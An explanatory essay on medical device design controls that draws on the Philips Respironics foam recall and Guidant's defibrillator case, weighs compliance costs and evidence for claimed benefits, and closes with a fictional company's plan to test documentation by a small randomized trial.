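In June 2021 Philips Respironics announced a recall that grew to more than 15 million ventilators and sleep apnoea machines. RAPS's *FDA inspection turns up more problems for Philips Respironics* reported that the machines' sound-dampening foam could break down and give off chemicals, and that the possible harms included cancer. The FDA sent inspectors that August, and they found that the company had years of records about the foam.

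| Date | What was on file |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | Complaints about foam in two ventilators |
| November 2015 | An email about another Philips company's new maintenance procedure for the foam |
| August 2016 | A laboratory report that this type of foam stands up badly to heat and humidity |
| November 2016 | A report that another type resists them far better |
| December 2018 | A new report that refers back to the August 2016 result |
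| January 2020 | A report that a sleep apnoea machine had exceeded formaldehyde limits in tests a year earlier |
| December 2020 | An assessment that the degraded foam "presents a significant biological risk" |

These were mostly laboratory reports and corrective-action records, the kind of evidence that a design file should refer to when it covers a possible change of material. They didn't prevent the failure, and almost five years passed between the August 2016 report and the recall. The inspectors listed at least 14 occasions when the company knew of concerns about the foam or its emissions, and each time they found the risk analysis missing, late or inadequate. These are the inspectors' observations, not a final ruling by the FDA.

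The records probably did speed up the diagnosis. A laboratory had identified the foam's weakness within a year of the complaints, and the engineers who returned to the problem in 2018 could look up the answer. But the delay that mattered came afterward, in deciding what to do. When the recall finally came, another gap in the records caused trouble, because the company had no documented analysis of why it had included some devices containing the foam and left out others.

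The records were most useful for establishing responsibility. The dated reports let the inspectors show what the company knew in 2016, 2018 and 2020, so the company would have struggled to argue that the problem was new in 2021. The FDA and the Justice Department later sought a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Philips' *Respironics FAQ* (2026) lists the inspection among the events that led to it. Testing of the ventilators was still going on in May 2026, so the amount of harm is less certain than the sequence of events.

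Similarly, Guidant changed the design of one of its implanted defibrillator models in November 2002 to stop electrical arcing that could disable it. According to the Justice Department, prosecutors charged that Guidant then falsely told the FDA that the change didn't affect safety or effectiveness. *Citing Flaws Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005) reported that doctors didn't hear about the flaw for more than three years, until shortly before a 2005 recall of about 29,000 devices. The design change helped patients who received new units but not those who already had the old ones.

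### What design controls cost a small company

In the 1996 forecast, the average cost of the whole rule for a manufacturer that designed its own devices was $11,085 a year with fewer than 20 employees and $12,258 with 250 or more. The amounts are similar because the larger companies already did much of the work. As a share of the value of shipments, though, the cost across all types of establishment was 1.36 percent for the smallest and 0.01 percent for the largest.

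According to GAO, the FDA also expected the new records to take about 2.1 million hours a year across 7,237 establishments. That averages roughly 290 hours each and includes records that have nothing to do with design. To help smaller companies, the FDA gave all companies an extra year before it enforced the design rules.

More recent figures are much higher but cover much more. Rogers cites a survey by Makower and colleagues (2010) of 204 mostly young companies, which put the average cost of getting a moderate-risk device through the FDA's usual route at $24 million and the delay at ten months. The companies supplied those figures themselves, and the figures cover everything the FDA asks for. The agency's 2024 analysis assumed that matching the US rule to ISO 13485 would reduce some companies' compliance work by 10 percent and save $540 million a year. That implies those companies spend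 more than $5 billion a year on their entire quality systems, but it doesn't show how much goes into design files. Nobody seems to have measured how long design controls alone delay a product.

### How strong the evidence is for each benefit

The FDA promised **fewer faults** from design controls, but the evidence for this benefit is weak. A maker who writes down requirements and tests against them will plausibly catch more mistakes, and the panel's 73 percent figure shows that people who knew the industry thought so. But no study has compared similar devices with and without design controls, and design remains a leading cause of recalls.

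The evidence that design files speed up investigations comes from individual cases. The feeding pump whose maker had no source code shows how badly an investigation can go without records, and the 2018 Philips report describes engineers using an old result. A researcher could test this properly by checking whether companies with better files find the cause of a fault sooner, but the recall studies don't.

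**Clearer accountability** is the best-supported benefit, though the evidence for it also comes from individual cases. Dated records let investigators reconstruct what Philips knew. The Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation, which was promised full access to the company's documents, could criticise specific choices, such as letting engineers rather than doctors decide what safety information to release, according to Fierce Healthcare's *panel chastises guidant over recall*. In both cases, the records survived and someone with legal power or a mandate read them. A company that expects such scrutiny may write less down, so the benefit depends partly on inspectors treating missing records as a fault.

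### Model M's evidence log

On 15 September, R. Lindqvist, who chairs the risk committee, asks whether the file is worth the trouble. L. Brandt, the head of risk, estimates that staff have spent 3,100 hours on it since January, including 2,400 on tests that the company would probably have run anyway. She adds a page of evidence on both sides to the file.

| Possible benefit | Evidence for | Evidence against |
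|---|---|---|
| Fewer faults | Unscripted testing, which the change plan required, stopped the release of the August version. | The June filter went out without the R2 test. |
| Faster investigation | Once Mensah noticed the missing test, the team confirmed the R2 failure in a day. | Customers had complained in July, and nobody checked the file. |
| Clearer accountability | The May and June records name the people who decided and the people who objected. | Nobody recorded why the team added programming data in March. |

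Brandt points out that the page has the same weakness as the recall studies, because there is no second Model M without a file. The company plans to build six small, low-risk models next year. She proposes giving full files to three chosen at random and short files to the others, then counting the faults customers find in the first six months. Even if all three models with full files did better than all three others, chance alone would produce that result 1 time in 20. Lindqvist approves the trial and asks her to count the hours as well.
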